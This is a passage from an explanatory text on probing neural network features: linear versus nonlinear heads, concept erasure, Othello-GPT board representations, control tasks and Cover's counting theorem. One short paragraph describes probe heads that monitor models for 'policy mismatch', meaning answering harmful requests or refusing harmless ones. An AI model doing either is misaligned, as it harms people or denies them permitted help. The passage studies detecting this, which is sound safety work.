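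A language model scores each word by multiplying its final hidden vector by a readout matrix with one row per word. The vocabulary usually has many more words than the hidden vector has entries, so the scores determine the vector if the readout matrix has full rank and the hidden vectors span their space. If two models give the same scores, their hidden vectors can then differ only by an invertible matrix, and by a shift if the readout has offsets. Such a change, *h* → *Ah* + *b*, is called affine.

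If a probe works on one of the models, a second probe that undoes the affine change and then applies the first gets identical scores on the other model. If the probe family does not include this second probe, a label could seem readable in one model and unreadable in the other, even though the two models behave identically.

To keep probes simple, Lee and Kondor also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, so sums and multiples of its members must belong to it too. They prove that, apart from the space containing only zero, the only spaces of continuous functions that satisfy both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratics are degree 2.

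Two examples show why the requirements are so restrictive. If a family contains *x*₁², replacing *x*₁ with *x*₁ + *x*₂ gives (*x*₁ + *x*₂)², and subtracting *x*₁² and *x*₂² leaves 2*x*₁*x*₂, so the family must contain products. Replacing *x*₁ with *x*₁ + 1 and subtracting *x*₁² leaves 2*x*₁ + 1, so it must contain linear functions and constants too. A family that contains a sine wave can't be finite-dimensional, because stretching the input gives sine waves of every frequency, and no finite-dimensional space contains them all.

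Full quadratics are large. On 768 features, one has 296,065 coefficients per output. Lee and Kondor therefore use a rank-1 quadratic, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a linear probe:

f(h) = (v₁·h + b₁)(v₂·h + b₂) + w·h + c

If *v*₁ picks out *x*₁ and *v*₂ picks out *x*₂, the first part is exactly the exclusive-or label. An affine change of coordinates alters the head's weights but not its form. Keeping only a few products of coordinates would also reduce the number of parameters, but the resulting head would depend on the choice of coordinates. In one regression test, Lee and Kondor rewrote a fitted full quadratic for new coordinates, and its predictions changed by no more than about 10⁻¹¹. A head restricted to the 50 products chosen in the old coordinates fell to an *R*² of −18.3 in the new ones.

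Their main test on real features used subject–verb agreement in three Pythia language models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained 30 linear probes for each of the two words, then trained heads on the resulting 60 scores per subject–verb pair to predict whether the words agree in number. This label is an exclusive-or by construction, since two singulars agree and so do two plurals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

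| Pythia model | Linear head | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The linear head beats chance, perhaps because singular and plural words are not equally common, which would make the class means differ. The full quadratic head does worse than the rank-1 head, even though it can represent every rank-1 quadratic. Its training AUROC is at least 0.995, which suggests overfitting.

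These gains come from comparing heads trained on 60 chosen scores, so they do not measure the gap on Pythia's frozen features. Lee and Kondor also trained heads directly on the two words' full hidden vectors, including one that multiplied features of one word by features of the other. Those heads scored 20 to 32 points below the rank-1 head trained on the 60 scores. A good quadratic probe of the hidden vectors exists, because a rank-1 quadratic of linear scores is also a quadratic function of those vectors, but training on the vectors did not find it. The experiment therefore shows that the right small head can find a product the researchers already knew about, but a routine comparison of two probes on the hidden vectors could have missed it.

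Exclusive-or labels also occur in monitoring. Lee and Kondor define a "policy mismatch" as a harmful request that a model answers or a harmless one that it refuses. A linear head given one score for the request's risk and one for the reply's refusal detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906, while the rank-1 quadratic head reached 0.976 with the same scores.

One limit of the case for polynomial heads is that the affine symmetry holds at the final readout, while researchers often probe middle layers. Swapping two units in a hidden ReLU layer leaves the computation intact if their outgoing weights move with them, but a general rotation does not, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, which could justify other heads.

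The theorem's other limit is that it requires the heads to form a linear space. A ReLU perceptron with *m* hidden units is also stable under every affine change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the matrix and the shift. The theorem excludes it only because the sum of two such perceptrons generally needs 2*m* hidden units. Rank-1 quadratics, which did best in the Pythia experiment, fail the requirement in the same way, since the sum of two of them usually has rank 2. Coordinate stability is a good reason to avoid heads tied to individual coordinates, but it does not favour polynomials over perceptrons.

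### Creating a gap by linear erasure

Researchers can also create a gap on purpose. Linear concept erasure changes the features so that linear probes can no longer predict a chosen label, often to keep later models from using an attribute such as gender. Since linear probes fail when the class means coincide, an eraser only has to make the means equal. The formula that Belrose and colleagues derived does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the features:

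r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, *W* rescales the features so that they have equal variance in every direction, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. *P* keeps only the components along directions that correlate with the label, and the formula subtracts these from the features. For a yes-or-no label there is at most one such direction, however many dimensions the features have.

Belrose and colleagues applied this to gender in BERT's features for short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

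Nonlinear heads can still recover much of the information that the eraser hides from linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same eraser to four image networks' features for photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces it reached 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the network, because the class means in a new sample are not exactly equal. A nonlinear head, a perceptron, reached 0.863 to 0.903.

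If the two classes had been Gaussians that differed only in their means, erasure would have made them identical and left the perceptron at chance. Its high score shows that the classes also differed in other ways, such as their spread or the relations between features. Before erasure, a linear probe could succeed without using any of those differences, so a near-zero gap on the original features would not have shown that the attribute was stored only along one direction.

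Erasing one label can also widen the gap for another. In the same study, He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from the features of hospital X-rays, then trained probes to detect a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, so the direction that predicted tubes also helped to predict the diagnosis. The linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while the perceptron's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. The gap grew from 0.011 to 0.166, although the backbone had not changed.

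Hiding a label from all heads is much harder. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared their eraser with earlier ones, some of them nonlinear, on BERT features. In their two main comparisons, nonlinear classifiers still predicted race or gender with accuracy 8 to 14 points above the majority rate after the best earlier method. Their method brought accuracy close to that rate by repeatedly reducing a measure of nonlinear dependence.

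However, a head that scores at chance after erasure may be too weak to recover the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, say that with existing nonlinear methods, it is unclear whether an attribute is gone or only harder to recover. They prove that their own method erases the attribute completely under ideal conditions, one of which is that the attribute is independent of everything else in the features. Ordinary training on finite data may not meet those conditions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that unless researchers know in detail how the data arose, no practical method can hide the attribute from every nonlinear head without damaging the features. In the worst case, the features could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

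### Two readings of the atomistic study

In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, boosted trees could still predict average atomic mass after a linear subtraction of composition, but ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, could not. The study described composition by the fractions of five elements and the number of atoms. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of those fractions, so ridge regression was bound to fail after the subtraction.

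The trees could only have reconstructed composition from information that the subtraction left in the features, although Steier, the study's author, calls their scores inflated. Suppose that a network's features include both the fraction of carbon, *c*, and its square. Subtracting the best straight line in *c* reduces the first feature to zero, but it turns the second into a curve that still shows roughly how far *c* is from its average. Other curved features can show whether *c* is above or below that average. Steier likewise writes that the residual "retains nonlinear functions of composition". If the trees were tested on molecules outside their training data, as the ridge probes were, their capacity alone could not have produced such high scores.

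The trees' scores are misleading only as a measure of how a molecule's atoms are arranged (its geometry). Steier interprets a different gap in the opposite way, as evidence that the network ANI-2x encodes rich geometric information nonlinearly. After the same kind of subtraction, ridge regression on ANI-2x's features predicted the energy difference between two electron orbitals with an *R*² of 0.331, while a perceptron with two hidden layers reached 0.784.

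Geometry cannot account for all of the perceptron's score. In the study, linear regression on composition alone explains 0.389 of the variance in this energy difference. A probe whose predictions were unrelated to composition could therefore score at most 0.611, so at least 0.17 of the perceptron's 0.784 must come from recovered composition. The comparison also mixes two procedures, because the perceptron's score comes from an earlier version of the subtraction, fitted on all the molecules at once. Under that version, ridge regression scored 0.276 rather than 0.331.

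Comparing isomers avoids this problem because they have the same formula but different arrangements of atoms, so a probe cannot tell them apart by composition. Steier trained logistic regression to pick which of two isomers had the larger energy difference. It was right for 87.6% of pairs with ANI-2x's features and 94.6% with those of PaiNN, a network trained to predict that energy difference. Training a nonlinear head on the same pairs would show how much of the geometric information in ANI-2x's features a linear probe misses.

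### Nonlinear features in trained networks

Erasure and artificial data show what a gap can detect, but not how often networks arrange information this way on their own. Much research on language models assumes that each concept has its own direction in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for exceptions. They called a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are independent or never active together. For example, a feature that combines latitude and longitude would typically split into two, but a circular feature would not.

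To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. By grouping similar dictionary vectors, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. By changing activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they also found evidence that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day is two days after Monday.

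These circles don't necessarily produce a gap. A linear probe can easily identify each of the seven days around a circle, as it can the twelve months above. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a line can also separate the weekend from the working week. A label would have to alternate around the circle to create a large gap. Engels and colleagues call the features linear because they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

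Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late time of day shifted a weekday's features towards the neighbouring day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) questioned whether the circle is continuous. They tested 22 clock times in Llama-3.1-8B and found shifts of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the features along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted, but moving them in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

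Gupta and colleagues also examined weekdays in about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text and found seven clusters with few points between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Clock time varied mostly along its own direction, almost at right angles to the weekday plane. This finding is more useful for probing, because it means a linear probe on all the features could read the time even though the circle barely encodes it.

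The clearest example of nonlinear storage comes from much smaller networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to memorize and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, gave each position in the sequence its own scale rather than its own direction. The paper compares the result to the layers of an onion because any direction through the features cuts across several layers.

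If a representation stores two ±1 values, *a* and *b*, as the single number *h* = *a* + 0.1*b*, then *h* can be −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 or 1.1. A linear probe with its threshold at zero reads *a* perfectly, but *b* alternates between −1 and +1 as *h* increases. The best threshold gets *b* right for three of the four values, and logistic regression gets it right for only two. A small nonlinear head can read *a* from the sign of *h*, subtract it, and read *b* from the sign of the remainder.

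Networks with 128 or more hidden units learned a separate linear subspace for each position, although Csordás and colleagues found that those representations were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. This suggests that a shortage of dimensions encourages nonlinear storage, but the task was artificial and even the largest network had only 1,024 hidden units. Neither the weekday circles nor the onions show that large language models store everyday labels where linear probes cannot find them. Linear probes can read the board from a network trained on Othello games, which seemed to store it nonlinearly until researchers labelled the board differently.

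## The Othello board: a gap that closed when the labels were redefined

Two players, black and white, play Othello on a board of 64 squares. The game begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour discs far from the new disc, which makes a disc's colour hard to work out from a list of moves.

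In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer Transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The network received only the sequence of squares played, with no board, rules or colours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

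### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then froze the network and trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the 512 activations at the latest move. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates in percent and the accuracy gap in percentage points.

| Layer | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear head, trained network | Gap | Linear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear head, untrained network | Gap |
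|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 15.6 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 18.7 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 20.5 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 2.5 |

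At layer 7, the nonlinear probe made almost no mistakes, while the linear probe was wrong on more than a fifth of the squares. Training the network improved the linear probe's accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points. The error rates varied by at most 0.1 points over 100 repetitions, so noise does not explain these differences.

The untrained-backbone baseline tests whether the head computed the board itself. An untrained network's features also contain traces of the moves, so a head that could simulate the game from those traces should have done well there too, but its error was 25.4% to 26.4%, close to the linear probe's. Training the network therefore added something the head needed, although the head may still have computed a small last step.

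### Editing the board inside the network

Accurate probes do not show that a network uses the information they extract. To test this, Li and colleagues chose one square in a partly played game and edited the activations until the head reported a different disc there. They kept the head's weights fixed and repeatedly applied gradient descent to the activation vector *h*:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

Here α is the step size and *L* is the cross-entropy between the head's prediction and the board they wanted. They edited only the activations at the latest move, starting in a middle layer and repeating the edit in every later one. Without the repeated edits, later layers could restore the original board from unchanged activations.

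They compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the network's *N* most probable moves and counted both the missing moves and the wrong ones. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network's predictions followed the edited board even when that board could not have appeared in training.

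This is strong evidence that the network uses a representation of the board. Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way", but that conclusion relied on the failure of the linear probes.

### Mine or theirs

The first clue to a better labelling was a single neuron, which Nanda describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The neuron was active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black usually plays the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

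Nanda then trained one linear probe for colour on black's turns and another on white's turns. Both were highly accurate, and the direction separating black from white in one was nearly the negative of that in the other. The probe trained on black's turns also worked fairly well on white's turns when its output was flipped.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) systematically compared colour labels with ownership labels. The ownership labels marked each square as empty, mine or yours, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for ownership reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer. For colour, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear head 98.7%. The linear probe for ownership was more accurate than the nonlinear head for colour in every layer they reported.

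Editing the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues gave a disc to the player about to move by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for the disc's square to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors on average. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear edits changed the predicted moves, though only at certain layers.

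The network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, were also consistent with the ownership labels. Some attended only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the head was computing colour from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-authored both papers, had expected a genuinely nonlinear one.

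### Why a linear probe cannot read colour

For an occupied square, let *c* be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

c = m × t

Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn. Suppose the features store these two variables along different directions, *u* and *v*:

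h = m u + t v + other terms

A linear probe can read *m* along *u* and *t* along *v*. But it would need opposite weights on black's and white's turns to read colour along *u*. Nanda's separate probes avoided this problem because *t* was constant within each training set.

The network can easily represent whose turn it is. A GPT-style Transformer adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence, and except after a skipped turn, the player to move depends only on whether the position is odd or even. A small nonlinear head can then multiply *m* by *t* to recover colour. Nanda speculated that the original heads had learned to do this. The scores are consistent with his suggestion, because such a head should recover colour no more accurately than a good linear probe recovers ownership.

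The algebra also explains why the linear probe for colour was right about 75% of the time. Whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is, and about 47% of squares are empty on average. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 73.5% of squares.

Li and colleagues' best linear score was higher, at 79.6%. If that probe identified every empty square, it got the colour right on about 62% of the occupied squares. Part of this advantage probably arises because the player who has just moved has gained discs and so tends to have more on the board. After black's first move, for example, there are four black discs and one white, and it is white's turn. A linear probe can use this imbalance to predict a disc's colour just from whose turn it is.

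The original experiment's success at editing the board could not show whether the network stores colour or ownership, because whose turn it is stays fixed at any given move, so changing a disc's colour also changes its owner.

Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. Colour is hard to read linearly from these features, but it was a mistake to infer that the board itself had no linear representation, because ownership and turn together determine every colour.

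### Measuring the gap with both sets of labels

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained both kinds of probe on each set of labels, using the released Othello-GPT and 1,000 new games. Garg also measured how well one could predict the labels without the network, from only who had placed each disc and when, ignoring all later changes of colour.

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear head | Gap | Disc placement only |
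|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, black, white | 74.5% | 89.2% | +14.7 points | 80% |
| Empty, mine, theirs | 98.6% | 98.5% | −0.1 points | 81% |

Changing the labels reduced the gap to nearly zero without any change to the network. Garg used separate games to choose the best type of probe for each square, so the score in the nonlinear column may include some linear probes, which would pull the gap towards zero. But linear accuracy was 98.6%, so the gap could not have exceeded 1.4 points.

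The head for colour did much worse than in the original study. Garg had about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues had, which probably made the product of ownership and turn harder to learn. The linear probe for ownership did not have to learn this product and was nearly perfect with the same number of positions.

The linear probe's 74.5% accuracy on colour is far above the 46% that Garg gives for chance, but below what a probe can achieve from disc placement alone. When Garg added the network's features to a linear probe that already had the placement information, accuracy on colour did not improve, but accuracy on ownership rose from 80.8% to 98.9%. Of the two linear scores, only the one for ownership is therefore evidence that the features encode the effects of captures.

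### The limits of searching for better labels

A large gap can mean that the researcher's labels are not the variables that the network represents. Similarly, changing the units of the spectral centroid in CLAP from hertz to semitones removed most of the gap. Nanda and colleagues call the danger of assuming that the network uses our variables "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and which description seems natural depends on the observer.

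Nanda's separate probes for black's and white's turns suggest a practical test. If linear probes succeed within each of two groups but fail on the combined data, the variable that defines the groups may be part of a better label. The test only works if someone thinks of the right variable. With 20 yes-or-no properties, there are more than a million ways to multiply a label by some subset of them, and products are only one kind of relabelling. A failed search therefore rules out only the labels that researchers tried, and the representation may still be linear under another reasonable label.

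Finding some label that a linear probe can read also means little, because any plane through the features defines such a label by which side a point is on. Ownership is convincing because a simple rule of the game defines it independently of the features, and because edits along its directions change the predicted moves as expected.

Even a good labelling may not show how a network behaves in general. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT can also separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish different kinds of illegal move. But it cites work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games, which could predict a move after one opening but not after another, even though both led to the same board. Cao and colleagues infer that probes can read the board almost perfectly from a network that probably relies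 on memorized sequences. The championship network is an imperfect example, since even the best probe in Li and colleagues' tests misread 9.4% of its squares.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared models' features without choosing board labels. They trained seven language models on Othello moves, fitted linear maps between the models' features, and found the features very similar. If an invertible linear map matched two models' features exactly, linear probes could read the same labels from both, but the comparison cannot show which labels those are.

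The ownership labels also do not show how the linear directions are organized. The standard probes use 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built these directions from one set of vectors for the squares and another for the three possible states. Their probe was 99% accurate with 57.5% as many weights, while a generic compression of the same size reached only 85%. Its scores are still linear functions of the features, so the gap cannot show whether this description is better than 192 unrelated directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network uses this structure, and they note that using such a probe requires knowing beforehand what structure to look for.

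## How much of the gap comes from the head, the data and the tuning

Relabelling the Othello board closed the gap without changing the network. A gap can also grow, shrink or change sign while the features and labels stay the same, if the researcher chooses a wider head, has fewer examples or tunes one probe more carefully than the other. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure one of these influences, how much a probe can memorize.

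### Control tasks

A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that a probe can learn only by memorizing. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 real tags, with common tags more likely. They used that tag every time the word appeared, so if "run" drew the adjective tag, it was always labelled an adjective. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same features with these labels and scored it on held-out sentences.

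Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can score well on the random tags by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. It can only guess the tags of new words, which keeps the best possible score a little below 100%. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. They couldn't assign each word a fixed random position because some sentences would be too short to contain it. Instead, they randomly gave each word one of three rules: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

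The random labels must be assigned to words, not to individual examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels among the examples of a three-way task, and held-out accuracy averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance. No probe, however large, can predict a shuffled label for a new example, so this test can reveal a mistake in the evaluation but cannot measure how much a probe memorizes.

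Outside word-level tasks, the researcher has to decide what a probe might recognize and memorize instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes its features from successive positions in a language model's written reasoning, so one of its controls gives each position a fixed random label. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the position each feature vector came from.

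### What the controls showed on ELMo

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Hewitt and Liang's probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo. By default, the nonlinear head had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. For the parent task, the simpler probe is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their features.

| Task and setting | Simpler probe, real labels | Simpler probe, random labels | Head, real labels | Head, random labels | Gap on real labels |
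|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 | +0.1 |
| Part of speech, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 97.5 | 93.4 | +0.4 |
| Part of speech, 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 97.2 | 80.6 | +0.2 |
| Parent word, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 92.3 | 93.0 | +3.3 |
| Parent word, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 93.8 | 93.1 | +3.4 |
| Parent word, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | −0.5 |

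With default settings, the nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe at predicting real part-of-speech tags and 21.6 points more accurate at memorizing random ones. Selectivity, which is accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random tags, was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on real tags may come from the nonlinear probe's greater capacity.

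Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the head's accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by 12.2 points on the random ones. Passing the linear probe's scores through a ten-number bottleneck limited it to ten dimensions and gave it the same number of weights as the ten-unit head. Between these two probes, the ReLU raised accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 16.6 points on the random ones.

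Dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but it did not stop the part-of-speech head from memorizing. Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity for parts of speech but made the probes much less accurate at finding each word's syntactic parent.

The gap of 3.3 points on the parent task was more sensitive to tuning. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the bilinear probe to 91.0% and lowered the head to 90.5%, so the gap changed sign. The true gap may still be positive, because Hewitt and Liang picked these settings by hand for high selectivity as well as accuracy. A head with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe by 1.8 points under its own chosen settings, down from 4.9. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence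 structure. However accurately it is measured, this gap does not compare linear functions with nonlinear ones, because a bilinear probe multiplies the features of the two words and so is not linear in the pair.

### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues replied that a lookup table with no trained weights solves a control task almost perfectly. It returns each word's training tag, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing words, although learning a language involves much memorization. "Why should we punish memorization?" they ask. They also object that control tasks remove ambiguity, since a word like "love" must always be a noun or always a verb.

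Hewitt and Liang found that the head often mistook singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, for plural ones. They suspected that it was combining separate signs of a plural and of a name, and so misrepresenting what ELMo encodes. Pimentel and colleagues answered that the head was still more accurate overall, and therefore the safer guide.

Their objection is strongest against using selectivity to choose a single probe. A researcher who reports both probes can still use control accuracy to see how much each could memorize, but cannot use it to correct the gap. Subtracting one selectivity from the other gives

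selectivity of head − selectivity of linear probe = gap on real labels − gap on control labels

For parts of speech, this is 0.1 − 21.6 = −21.5 points. The negative result shows that the head had a large unused capacity to memorize, not that the linear probe found 21.5 points more grammar.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) uses this difference as its main measure of nonlinearity and calls it the "linear separability gap". The gap was negative on average across 25 language models, even for identifying a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", where the head was more accurate than the linear probe. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that part of the head's extra accuracy came from memorizing. But finding a base form largely requires remembering which words belong together, so subtracting accuracy on the control task also removes some of the ability that the real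 task needs.

Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the features as well as the probe. Features that clearly identify each word make its random tag easier to learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a control task on GPT-2 before and after resetting its weights to random values. The reset lowered a perceptron's accuracy on random tags from 69.6% to 45.7% and a linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe also scored differently across ELMo's layers, with 71.2% on random tags from the first contextual layer and 65.2% from the second. They attribute the difference to word identity being harder to extract from the second layer.

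Comparing two probes on the same features avoids part of this problem. *Probing via Prompting* instead used a learned mixture of all of GPT-2's layers for the perceptron and only the last layer for the linear probe, so the perceptron's 4.5-point lead on the real tags could come from the extra layers.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two camps. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed keeping the real labels and comparing the features with vectors that identify only the word. Zhu and Rudzicz derived nearly the same error for this method as for control tasks when both use log loss. But they assumed that the random labels are independent of the features, which is false when each word keeps one random tag and the features identify the word. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two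 criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They count this as good agreement because accuracy and log loss agreed about as weakly, but the two criteria would often select different probes. Both tended to favour small probes with slight weight decay.

### How many labels a linear probe can memorize

A linear probe's 71.2% on random tags shows that it can memorize too. For yes-or-no labels, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the exact number of labelings of *N* points that a plane through the origin can separate:

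C(N, d) = 2 × [sum of (N − 1 choose k) for k = 0 to d − 1]

Here *d* is the number of dimensions, and the points must be in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. Randomly scattered points almost always meet this condition.

The proof in Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Every separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if a separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

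C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Repeating this step gives the formula. There are 2^N labelings, so the separable fraction equals the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When *N* is at most *d*, this chance is 1, so a plane can separate the points under any labeling. When *N* is 2*d*, there are 2*d* − 1 tosses, and by symmetry exactly half of all outcomes have fewer than *d* heads, so a linear probe can fit half of all labelings.

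An offset adds one dimension to the count. For the four corners of a square, a line with an offset has *d* = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. A line cannot produce the other two, which are exclusive-or and its reverse.

Llama-3.1-8B has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on one of its layers can fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,096 examples in general position, and half of all labelings of 8,192. The share it can fit drops sharply around that point, from about 98% for 8,000 examples to about 1% for 8,400. If a researcher labelled 4,000 sentences by tossing a coin, the probe could reach 100% accuracy on them and would still score about 50% on new sentences labelled the same way.

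Cover also calculated how often the training points determine the label of a new one. A new point is ambiguous if two planes that fit all the training labels classify it differently. For random labels that happen to be separable, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are 2*d* training points. With many dimensions, the ambiguous share then falls as 1/(*N*/*d* − 1). At *d* = 4,096, it takes about 12,300 examples to reduce the share to a half and 45,000 to reduce it to a tenth. Real labels usually require far fewer examples because those of the same class tend to lie together and training tends to place the plane between the classes, neither of which Cover's calculation includes.

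A nonlinear function can likewise fit its training data well without predicting new data well. Coil and Cheney (2025), in *What Makes Freezing Layers in Deep Neural Networks Effective?*, found that greater linear separability does not adequately explain why networks with frozen random layers generalize better.

### The misconception study

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the features from the effects of sample size and training. Its smaller dataset contains wrong answers to school mathematics questions, labelled by the error behind them. For example, the answer "2 ≤ n" to "Solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7" is labelled as applying the same operation instead of its inverse. The larger dataset contains word problems, labelled by the mathematical concept they require. Each dataset yields 12 comparisons, from six language models with two kinds of prompt,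 one showing the question with an answer option and the other showing the question alone.

| | Misconceptions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled items | 565 | 15,384 |
| Distinct questions | 391 | 3,846 |
| Classes | 23 | 25 |
| Linear probe's macro-F1 | 0.308 to 0.389 | 0.729 to 0.797 |
| Head minus linear probe | −0.024 to +0.012 | +0.007 to +0.032 |
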